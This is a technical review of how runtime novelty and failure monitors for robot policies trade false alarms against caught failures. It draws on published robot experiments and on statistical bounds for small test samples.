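Continually adding new frames to the calibration data lets the monitor adapt to a changed kitchen, but it can also make the monitor stop flagging a hazard. Suppose the calibration set has 9,000 frames and someone leaves a corkscrew on the table for five minutes. At 10 frames a second, this adds 3,000 corkscrew frames. The p-value of a new corkscrew frame is close to zero at first, but by then it averages about 0.125, which is too high to look suspicious. Liu, Prinster and Orabona call this test-time contamination. Their test avoids it by comparing new scores only with a fixed reference set, and it lowers the return on each bet to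 allow for that set's limited size. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference set fixed for this reason.

A fixed reference set can't adapt to harmless changes, however. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, keep adapting the threshold but let it move only after successful episodes:

γ ← γ + η(*a* − α),

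where *a* is 1 if the episode had an alarm and 0 if not. With α = 10% and a step size η of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten has an alarm. For scores between 0 and 1, the average false-alarm rate over *N* successes is guaranteed to be within 21/*N* of the target. That is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100.

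In simulations with changes in light, objects, camera position and wear, the monitor raised false alarms in 8.2% to 8.9% of successful episodes. That rate rose to between 19% and 37% when light and objects changed together. Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every episode instead of only after successes. Correct alarms then raised the threshold too, until the monitor flagged only 0.5% of successes and 29% of failures, compared with 8.2% and 94% when only successes counted. The 94% is weak evidence of early warning, because it includes alarms at any time before the episode ended. Every failure in these simulations ran to the time limit, so an alarm based only on elapsed time could have flagged all of them with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

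The success-only rule requires knowing whether each episode succeeded, but stopping the robot at an alarm prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have. The rule uses a score that predicts failure, and it would have another weakness with a novelty score. If a person's hand is near the gripper and the robot still folds the towel, the episode counts as a success and the alarm as false. After enough such episodes, the threshold would rise until a hand no longer triggered an alarm. An engineer could prevent this by capping the threshold or having a person review each alarm before it counts as false.

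In *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), a person labels every input that the monitor flags and a random sample of those it accepts, and the system uses these labels to set the threshold. Without the sample, no one would find the hazards that the monitor scores as familiar. If the person checks one in five accepted inputs, each hazard found among them counts as five in the estimate of missed hazards. The system flags everything at first and relaxes the threshold only when a cautious upper estimate of the share of hazards missed is below the chosen limit.

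The ASAT guarantee assumes independent inputs and a fixed mix of hazards. When the hazards change, the monitor can exceed the limit until it has adapted. Yamada and colleagues tested ASAT on image benchmarks. On a robot, a person would have to label whole events, since nobody can label ten frames a second. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) suits robots better in this respect because it updates its threshold using only occasional expert labels.

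*WATCH* adapts only to conditions that the calibration data already cover. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current inputs. For example, if a few calibration rollouts took place in the evening, they count for more once the robot starts working evenings. If none resemble the new lighting, reweighting can't help, and the martingale should raise an alarm. *WATCH* also raises an alarm when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, but it needs those correct answers during deployment. For a robot policy, they would have to come from rollout outcomes or from a person.

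## How many false alarms do real robots produce?

In published tests on real robot arms, novelty scores have flagged between 17% and 100% of successful rollouts. Most of these figures come from deliberately changed scenes and are based on fewer than 30 successes. Studies of mobile robots often report an AUROC without choosing a threshold, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

### Towels and spills

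Xu and colleagues gave their two-armed robot two jobs. In the first, it folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table. In the second, one arm stood a fallen cup upright while the other wiped up the spill. To make the folding scene unfamiliar, they crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula. Crumpled towels were rare in the training data, and the spatula was new. In the spill scene, they replaced the usual towel with a green one.

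With these changes, the policies succeeded in 29 of 50 folding attempts, down from 48, and in 20 of 50 wiping attempts, down from 41.

The detectors were supposed to flag at most 5% of successful rollouts. With thresholds calibrated only on familiar rollouts, most detectors got worse in the changed scenes, and in some cases nearly every success raised an alarm (a TNR close to zero). Thresholds calibrated on successes from the same changed scene did better, but this left only 12 successes for testing with the crumpled towel and 6 with the green one. With 6 successes, a single false alarm changes the false alarm rate by 17 percentage points.

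On the real robot, the best detectors had an average balanced accuracy of about 74%. A detector with that accuracy would flag 52% of successes if it caught every failure, or 32% if it caught 80% of failures.

Xu and colleagues reply that many of the flagged successes were poor ones. In the changed scenes, the robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it finished the job, and they suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable if the robot's owner wants it stopped whenever it works badly, but then slow and jerky rollouts should count as failures from the start, for every detector. An owner who only cares whether the towels get folded would still consider these alarms needless.

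The same method did better in simulation. The camera jumped 10 cm upwards during the rollout, but thresholds set from familiar rollouts still worked well. Xu and colleagues found that the real policies were more sensitive to the changes they faced than the simulated policies were to the camera jump, so a low false-alarm rate in simulation may not carry over to real robots.

Some false alarms may also have causes other than the camera. Xu and colleagues observed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple readings of the robot's own state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

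### Folding rope and pushing chairs

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER, which combines a novelty score with a measure of how uncertain the policy's actions are, on two real tasks and three simulated ones. In the first real task, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape. The researchers changed the rope's starting position or twisted the rope about its own axis. The twist isn't visible at the start, but the rope springs back once the arm has put it down. In the second, a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table from changed starting positions. The data for this task came from earlier recordings by Agia and colleagues.

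The table shows the share of successful rollouts that each method flagged. All the novelty scores use the policy's own image features. RND (random network distillation) is the novelty part of FIPER, used alone. The success counts come from the reported success rates, so some are approximate.

| Task | Calibration rollouts | Familiar successes tested | Shifted successes tested | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | RND | FIPER |
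|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rope (real) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70% | 24% | 33% | 30% |
| Chair (real) | 10 | 0 | 13 | 100% | 17% | 39% | 7% |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 50 | 89 | 171 | 80% | 23% | 74% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 50 | 120 | 216 | 49% | 10% | 58% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 50 | 60 | 44 | 83% | 7% | 69% | 56% |
| Average false-alarm rate | | | | 76% | 16% | 55% | 35% |
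| Average share of failures caught | | | | 99% | 55% | 89% | 92% |

PCA-kmeans flagged every chair rollout at the first step. The chair started in a new position, so the first image was already unfamiliar, and the alarm did not indicate whether the push would succeed. logpZO had the lowest average false-alarm rate but missed almost half of the failures.

For each score, Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that best balanced accuracy and speed over all five tasks. PCA-kmeans got a separate threshold for each time step, which doesn't limit the false-alarm rate per rollout, while logpZO and RND got a constant conformal threshold, so part of the gap between PCA-kmeans and logpZO may come from the thresholds. Choosing these settings by their results on the same tasks also makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

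### False alarms in familiar scenes

The target false-alarm rates in these tests ranged from 1% to 10%, and the table gives averages across those targets. The tests on real robots can't show whether the targets were met, because every test rollout was shifted. The simulated figures mix familiar and shifted rollouts, but they still imply a minimum false-alarm rate for the familiar ones.

With the T-shaped block, RND flagged 69% of the 104 successes, or about 72. At most 44 of these were in shifted conditions, so at least about 28 were among the 60 successes in familiar conditions. RND's false-alarm rate there was therefore roughly 46% or more, several times the highest target. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 70% for PCA-kmeans.

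A likely cause of RND's false alarms is that its network was trained on the same 50 rollouts used to set the threshold, which makes the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee strictly requires separate data, but report that sharing the data worked well in their experiments. That may be true for FIPER as a whole, because the action score can suppress many of the novelty score's alarms.

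### Requiring two signs of trouble

Römer and colleagues compared FIPER's rule, which requires both unfamiliar images and uncertain actions, with an alarm on either sign, under three types of threshold. The figures are averages over all five tasks:

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both signs | Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
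| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either sign | Separate for each time step | 100% | 95% |
| Either sign | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% |

Requiring both signs removed most of the false alarms. The stricter conformal band then halved the remaining rate but missed more failures.

Suppose the towel robot makes 480 attempts in a shift and 24 of them fail. At the rates in the first row, the monitor would catch 22 failures and interrupt 160 successful folds. With the conformal band, it would catch 17 failures and interrupt 73 successful folds, so only about one in five alarms would be correct. These rates come from tests with many deliberately changed scenes, so an ordinary day should produce fewer false alarms. But even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones, because successes are much more common than failures.

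The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a warning could prevent and how much work it takes to check each alarm. Römer and colleagues point out that early warnings can be worth many false alarms in robotic surgery. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, but a person has to check every alarm.

### The same scores on other robots

A score that raises few false alarms on one robot can raise many on another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested logpZO and RND on a real robot with a policy trained for many tasks. RND flagged 60% of successful rollouts. logpZO flagged 51%, compared with 17% on the real chair task and 24% on the real rope task. The paper's own uncertainty score, VFD, flagged 13% but caught only 60% of failures.

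The same paper also tested the detectors with a perturbed camera. logpZO caught 99% of failures but also flagged 68% of successes, and RND caught all failures but flagged 78% of successes. Operators have little reason to stop a robot for an alarm that sounds in most rollouts, whether they succeed or fail. Under the same perturbation, a score of action uncertainty that FIPER also uses caught 73% of failures and flagged only 26% of successes.

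Results also vary between tasks. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, logpZO's AUROC for separating failed steps from normal ones ranged from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.85 over six tasks. These figures can't be converted into false-alarm rates without a threshold, but they show that a result from a single task could be misleading. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) explain that visual anomaly detectors raise false alarms because they don't distinguish failures from harmless deviations.

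### What ten rollouts can show

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarm in 10 successful rollouts. If its true false-alarm rate were 26%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten clean rollouts are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. For *n* successes without a false alarm, the upper limit is

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

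| Successes without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,437 | 0.21%, or one in 480 |

A perfect result with the green towel, on only 6 successes, is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The towel robot's owner wants at most one needless stop in 480 folds. To confirm that rate, the owner would need about 1,437 successful folds without a false alarm, which would take three full shifts at one fold a minute.

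*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses 20 successful test rollouts per task, twice as many as the rope task provides. If one task produced no false alarms, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be 14%. If all 80 successes produced none, the limit would fall to 3.7%, but only for the average over the tasks, and one task could still have a much higher rate.

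That paper also treats early alarms more strictly than most. It counts an alarm in a failed rollout as a detection only if the alarm comes when the failure begins or later, and it reports earlier alarms separately. Under the usual rule, an alarm at a harmless reflection counts as correct if the robot happens to drop the towel a minute later. False-alarm rates based only on successful rollouts leave out all such alarms.

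Small samples make comparisons between methods uncertain too. On the rope task, FIPER raised false alarms in 3 of 10 successful rollouts (30%) and PCA-kmeans in 7 of 10 (70%). The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 7% to 65% and 35% to 93%. Both methods scored the same ten rollouts, so a more precise, rollout-by-rollout comparison is possible, but even that isn't conclusive. If the methods disagreed on only four rollouts, all in FIPER's favour, a split at least that one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. On the chair task, FIPER's 7% is about one false alarm in 13 successes, with an interval of 0.2% to 36%.

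The plus-or-minus figures in these papers can make the results look more precise than they are. Römer and colleagues report the 70% for PCA-kmeans with a standard deviation of zero, but that figure measures only how much the results vary across five random seeds on the same recordings. It doesn't include the variation between different sets of ten rollouts. For RND on the chair task, changing the seed alone gave a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

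The calculations above also assume that rollouts are independent. Ten attempts on one afternoon share the same daylight, camera position and rope. If those conditions happen to reduce false alarms, they do so in all ten attempts, and the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one. Ten rollouts spread over several weeks would be better evidence.

A monitor that learns from recorded failures has the same problem. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 on a physical robot, but the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.00 because there were only 8 successful attempts. To test whether the small number of training examples explained the robot's weaker results, the researchers cut a simulated dataset down to the same counts of failures and successes. The median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, while comparable monitors on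 the two robot tasks reached only 0.70 and 0.60, so the robot data must differ in other ways. One difference is that the operator stopped failing attempts early, which left only about two seconds of video after each failure began.

### 200,000 frames from mobile robots

Video from mobile robots offers far more frames. Mantegazza and colleagues, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, published three datasets with more than 200,000 frames in total:

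- Tunnels: 143,070 frames from a simulated drone in underground water tunnels, with dust, wet ceilings and hanging roots as anomalies
- Factory: 12,040 frames from a real drone, with artificial mist and a strip of tape across its path
- Corridors: 52,607 frames from a real wheeled robot under a university building, with eight kinds of anomaly

The training frames are all normal, and 40% to 53% of the labelled test frames are anomalous. An autoencoder applied to whole frames shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels had an AUROC of 0.82 in the tunnels, 0.90 in the factory and 0.74 in the corridors.

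*Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) labels which of these anomalies are dangerous to the robot. The next table combines the corridor labels with the earlier AUROCs. "Patches" means the autoencoder scored 64-by-64-pixel pieces of a frame shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.

| Corridor anomaly | Whole frame | Patches | Dangerous? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
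| Camera defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Mats on the floor | 0.85 | 0.38 | No |
| Cable on the floor | 0.70 | 0.81 | Sometimes |
| Person | 0.67 | 0.73 | Sometimes |
| Cellophane across the corridor | 0.66 | 0.70 | Sometimes |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.81 | Sometimes |
| Screws and bolts | 0.48 | 0.30 | Sometimes |
| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.41 | No |

The autoencoder detected harmless mats much better than screws on whole frames, though screws could puncture an inflated tyre. An alarm at a mat is a correct detection under the benchmark, but a delivery robot's operator would consider it a false alarm. A patrol robot's operator might want to be alerted to the mat.

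The same problem affects the factory dataset. The dataset labels mist as harmless and tape as dangerous, and 2,812 of the 3,177 anomalous test frames show mist. An AUROC for the whole dataset therefore depends mainly on the harmless anomaly.

A newer detector that combined an autoencoder with a normalizing flow reached AUROCs of 0.86, 0.93 and 0.72 on the three datasets. Both detectors were trained only on the robots' own normal images, without a pretrained encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, so a current monitor might do better. Such an encoder would probably help most with new content. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) explains that anomalies such as an open pothole are harder to detect than blur or changed brightness, because the detector has to represent what the image contains.

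Mantegazza and colleagues also ran the newer detector on a real drone, which stopped and turned back when the score rose. The drone avoided a thin strip of tape that its obstacle sensors would have missed. This shows that a novelty alarm can prevent a collision, but one successful flight isn't enough to estimate how often the drone would turn back for no reason.

Needless returns may be acceptable for this kind of robot. The datasets came from a project in which drones inspect water tunnels several kilometres long without any contact with their operators. If a drone crashes, the operators lose it along with any record of what caused the crash. A false alarm wastes only one flight, and the operators can then look at the image, tell the system to ignore that sight in future and send the drone back in.

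### False alarms per hour

No one appears to have published how many false alarms per hour a camera-based novelty score produces during a long robot deployment. The closest reports either describe robots without such a monitor or measure something else.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot that processed 108 motors in a factory. The researchers built an anomaly monitor for long-term use, but it wasn't active during that run. The monitor uses a separate check for each expected problem instead of one novelty score. For example, a simple brightness measurement detects a failed worktable lamp, and a vision-language model looks for foreign objects. The lamp never failed during the factory run, and the brightness check detected every lighting fault in later stress tests. Those tests measure missed faults, but how often a monitor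 interrupts work without cause can only be measured during normal operation.

*AutoInspect* (2024) describes a 49-day deployment of a walking inspection robot at a research facility. The robot made two trips each weekday, totaling about 13 hours. People had to intervene 25 times, or nearly twice per hour. Nine of the interventions were serious, such as restarting the navigation software or telling the robot where it was. These were real faults rather than false alarms, and one software bug appeared only after long operation, when the computer had heated up and slowed down. A monitor could also have problems that develop too slowly to appear in a test of 20 rollouts.

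Even seven weeks of this kind of work would provide limited evidence about a monitor's false alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, 13 hours without one are compatible with a rate of up to 0.23 per hour at 95% confidence, or almost two per eight-hour shift. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one per shift would take 24 hours of active work without a false alarm.

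Labelled frames are a poor substitute for those hours. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) used 692 labelled frames to choose the alarm threshold for a monitor on a robot arm that reaches for a door handle. About 554 of the frames were normal, so the smallest false-alarm rate above zero that could be measured on them is one in 554. At 10 frames a second, that rate would mean about 65 flagged frames an hour. The monitor flagged a hand that briefly blocked the camera's view, but in another run it raised no alarm when the gripper collided with the handle.

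## Does an unfamiliar view mean that the robot will fail?

An unfamiliar view often makes failure more likely, but it doesn't settle whether a particular attempt will fail. The towel robot can end up in any of four situations:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar view | Neat fold under the usual lamp | Towel slips from the gripper under the usual lamp |
| Unfamiliar view | Neat fold under a dim lamp | Cloth catches on the corkscrew |

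Even a perfect novelty score, one that raises an alarm for every unfamiliar view and no others, would make two mistakes about failure. It would interrupt the good fold under the dim lamp and miss the slipped towel. Guérin and colleagues describe the first mistake as a loss of availability, because the system stops when it could have worked, and the second as a loss of safety.

They also measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss, by simulating one from the known labels of 27 unfamiliar image sets. It usually missed more than 7% of the errors when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, and more when the images had a changed appearance. The share depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong and every image of a new class wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, the perfect detector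 catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 1,000 unfamiliar ones, it catches 1,000 of 1,630, or 61%. A robot that works in the same kitchen every day sees a mix closer to the second, so many of its failures will probably happen on familiar views.

Image benchmarks with new classes can't show when a score wrongly flags an input that the system would handle correctly, because a classifier always fails on a class it has no label for. A robot policy, however, can fold a green towel well without having a label for it.

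### Closing boxes of a new size

The clearest example is a simulated task by Agia and colleagues, in which two robot arms close a box with three lids. The policy, trained on 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes of familiar sizes and 41% with boxes rescaled beyond the range in the demonstrations.

Three of the monitors summed the Mahalanobis distance over the rollout. Each used features from a different encoder and a threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar successes. The table also includes two monitors that don't measure novelty. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm in failed rollouts, which had a limit of 24 seconds.

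| Monitor | Familiar sizes: failures caught | Familiar sizes: TNR | New sizes: failures caught | New sizes: TNR | New sizes: first alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy's own encoder | 25% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 15.5 s |
| Action consistency (STAC) | 100% | 94% | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 100% | 89% | 69% | 95% | 21.0 s |

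All three novelty scores flagged every rollout with new sizes, so an alarm did not help predict whether the lids would close. The scores' accuracy across both conditions combined was still 78% to 79%, which hides this problem.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, also tests two camera-image encoders, CLIP and ResNet. The policy's own encoder processes point clouds, which Agia chose partly because a 5% change in an object's size might barely show in an image. Yet the two image encoders also led to an alarm in every rollout. Agia also tried nearest-neighbour distances, with *k* set to 1, 5 and 10, and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

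Adding up the scores probably contributed to the false alarms. The ResNet total took 15.5 seconds to cross its threshold, which suggests that individual frames were only moderately more unusual than normal. A threshold on single frames might have flagged fewer successes. But adding up the scores can't fully explain the false alarms, because STAC also does this and accepted 93% of the successes.

STAC compares the movements that the policy plans at one step with those it plans at the next, and its score rises when the plans conflict. The successes and failures with new boxes therefore differed in the planned actions. STAC can miss failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44%. Agia and colleagues combined it with a vision-language model that checks the video for progress, and the combined system, Sentinel, caught 93%.

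Novelty did predict failure in PushT, another of the simulated tasks that Agia and colleagues used, in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They explain that unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure there, because the policy tended to fail by leaving the block on the target in the wrong orientation, which successful rollouts may rarely include. The two don't reliably coincide, however. In the FIPER tests, two of the three novelty scores flagged most successful rollouts on a task of the same kind.

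The paper's real-robot results cover 10 successful and 10 failed attempts to push a chair under a table, but omit the embedding scores. The true negative rate of 0% therefore comes only from simulation, although PCA-kmeans later flagged every success in recordings of the same chair task.

### Reacting only to shifts that hurt

One response is to judge a monitor by the mistakes it catches, whether or not the input was familiar. Guérin and colleagues recommend this, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* adopts it, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to aircraft that land by camera. This changes how researchers test a score, but not necessarily the score itself. It can also change the reference set, because inputs that the network gets wrong should no longer count as normal. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified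 training images, the share of errors that one detector caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), Farid, Veer and colleagues base the alarm entirely on performance. They define a new environment as out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. Each trial has a cost between 0 and 1. In their grasping task, the cost is 0 if the arm lifts the object properly and 1 if it doesn't.

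The method first needs a limit on how badly the policy should perform in familiar conditions. It takes this from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned policy can do on new cases than on its training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most

*B* = *C*<sub>train</sub> + √*R*, where *R* = [*D*<sub>2</sub>(*P*‖*P*<sub>0</sub>) + ln(2√*m* / (δ/2)³)] / (2*m*).

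Here *C*<sub>train</sub> is the average cost over *m* training environments. Training starts from a probability distribution over policies, *P*<sub>0</sub>, and produces another, *P*, from which the engineer draws the policy to deploy. *D*<sub>2</sub> measures how far apart the two distributions are. Training minimises the whole bound, so it favours a distribution that gives low cost and stays close to *P*<sub>0</sub>.

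The robot then performs *n* trials in the new setting, and the detector raises an alarm if their average cost satisfies

*C*<sub>new</sub> > *B* + √(ln(1/δ′) / (2*n*)).

The last term allows for bad luck in a small number of trials. A false alarm is an alarm raised in a setting where the policy does no worse than in training, and its probability is at most δ + δ′.

For grasping mugs, Farid and colleagues report *B* = 0.1 with δ = 0.01. Setting δ′ = 0.04 limits false alarms to 5%, and the formula then requires this many failures:

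| Trials in the new setting | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 23 |

(With 500 training mugs, the printed formula gives a bound of at least 0.14. That would raise the last count to 27 and leave the others unchanged.)

On a real arm, the detector raised an alarm after three attempts to grasp bowls, which the policy had never trained on. It also raised one when the researchers spread the mugs over a range of 0.5 metres, but not over smaller ranges. The guarantee covers a single check after a fixed number of trials. Checking after every grasp creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the real false-alarm rate could exceed 5%. Farid and colleagues leave repeated checking to future work.

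The researchers also tested a drone that chooses a manoeuvre from a depth image. In one simulated setting, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's expected cost. Two scores based on the policy's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets from this setting, while the task-driven detector flagged 0.1%. The comparison didn't include a feature distance.

On the real drone, wind from a fan eventually set off the alarm. The policy's depth image doesn't show wind, so a novelty score on that image would have missed this failure in a familiar view. But the detector raised no alarm when the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles. After ten flights, the evidence for a harmful shift had reached at least 81%, short of the 95% required for an alarm.

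### Reacting to anything outside the tested range

The opposing argument is that the alarm is justified even when the robot would have succeeded, because engineers don't know before deployment how often it succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. Tests in the usual kitchen give a failure rate for that kitchen, but not for a dim one. One successful fold under the dim lamp adds very little, because a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

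*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes detecting use outside the intended scope a separate part of the safety argument, because engineers can rarely guarantee that a system stays inside it. The paper questions the use of learned detectors for this, because no representative data exist from outside the scope. An engineer can therefore measure a detector's false-alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate. The paper favours simpler checks with a known effect. For example, if half of all use outside the scope happens because a car has left Germany, and a location check detects 99% of those cases, the check detects 49.5% of all use outside the scope.

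Aviation guidance also separates the questions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European regulator, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. An input monitor checks whether the image plausibly belongs to the conditions the system was designed for, whether or not the network is about to make a mistake. The paper proposes a monitor for the internal representation that rejects a prediction if the features the network normally relies on are missing. It calls such inputs "out of model scope", a term Guérin and colleagues use differently.

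Sinha and colleagues support both positions. They argue that uncertainty about a model's input isn't enough to monitor a whole robot, since a drone that misses a distant bird is in less danger than one that misses a nearby tree. But they also note that a household robot can decline to handle an unfamiliar object instead of dropping and damaging it.

The best objection to the performance-based position is that the robot has to fail before the alarm sounds. That may be acceptable when the robot grasps three bowls badly, but not when it collides with a person three times. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using predicted costs in future.

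The best reply to the other position is that a novelty score doesn't mark the edge of the tested range, so someone still has to decide how much difference is too much. Enough successes outside that range can also be evidence that the policy works there. The detector by Farid and colleagues can classify a new setting as no worse than training, but this takes many trials. At δ′ = 0.04, even if the policy were known to fail in exactly 5% of familiar trials, the detector's formula would require 644 new trials without a failure, whereas an exact binomial test would require 63.

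Whether the alarms in the box experiment were right depends on which position one takes. Of every 100 alarms at new box sizes, 41 came in rollouts that succeeded, but all 100 correctly identified a condition in which the failure rate had risen from 9% to 59%. If stopping only forfeits the attempt, stopping every time is worthwhile when a failure does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a success does good (0.41/0.59). The case for stopping is stronger if slow or jerky successes count as failures, as Xu and colleagues suggest. In the drone's rearranged obstacle field, by contrast, expected performance was no worse than in training, so there was no more reason to stop.

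### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Even an engineer who wants an alarm for every unfamiliar view may not get one from a feature distance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats.

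Li and colleagues estimated the best result that any score could achieve by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on a difficult set of new classes. A curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't, so calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong.

Like Ren and colleagues, they found that many feature directions only add noise. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set worsened detection on others.

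Better density estimates don't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar data scores each number by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Using the number itself as the score gives 0.921, because the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger. If their mean were −2 instead, the AUROC of this second score would fall to 0.079. An engineer who doesn't know how the inputs will change has good reason to accept the weaker distance score, since it works in both directions.

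The paper's evidence comes from image and text classifiers, and only some of it applies to robots. A policy's encoder can miss a corkscrew for the same reason that the classifier confused dogs with cats. The problem of irrelevant directions should also apply to robots, unless the engineer has recorded failures and can train a probe on them.

Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image because several labels are correct. Similarly, a robot policy's actions may vary because there are several good ways to do the task. In the box experiment, a monitor based on this variation caught only 28% of failures with new sizes.

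But the feature distances in the box experiment flagged every rollout with a new size, so the experiment isn't an example of the detection failure that Li and colleagues describe. The error was treating those alarms as predictions of failure. A feature distance may be the right measure for an engineer who wants to know whether a frame resembles the ones used in testing, provided that the encoder represents the relevant differences.

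Li and colleagues point out that engineers design and train networks to give the same output when only the appearance changes, so using those outputs to detect changed appearance conflicts with that aim. Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy under changed appearance by more than 10%. A separate monitor with its own encoder avoids this conflict, because it can respond to the dim lamp while the policy learns to ignore it. However, a policy's own features can remain sensitive to changes that the policy can handle. In the box experiment, they produced the earliest alarms of the three encoders, although the policy still closed 41% of the boxes.
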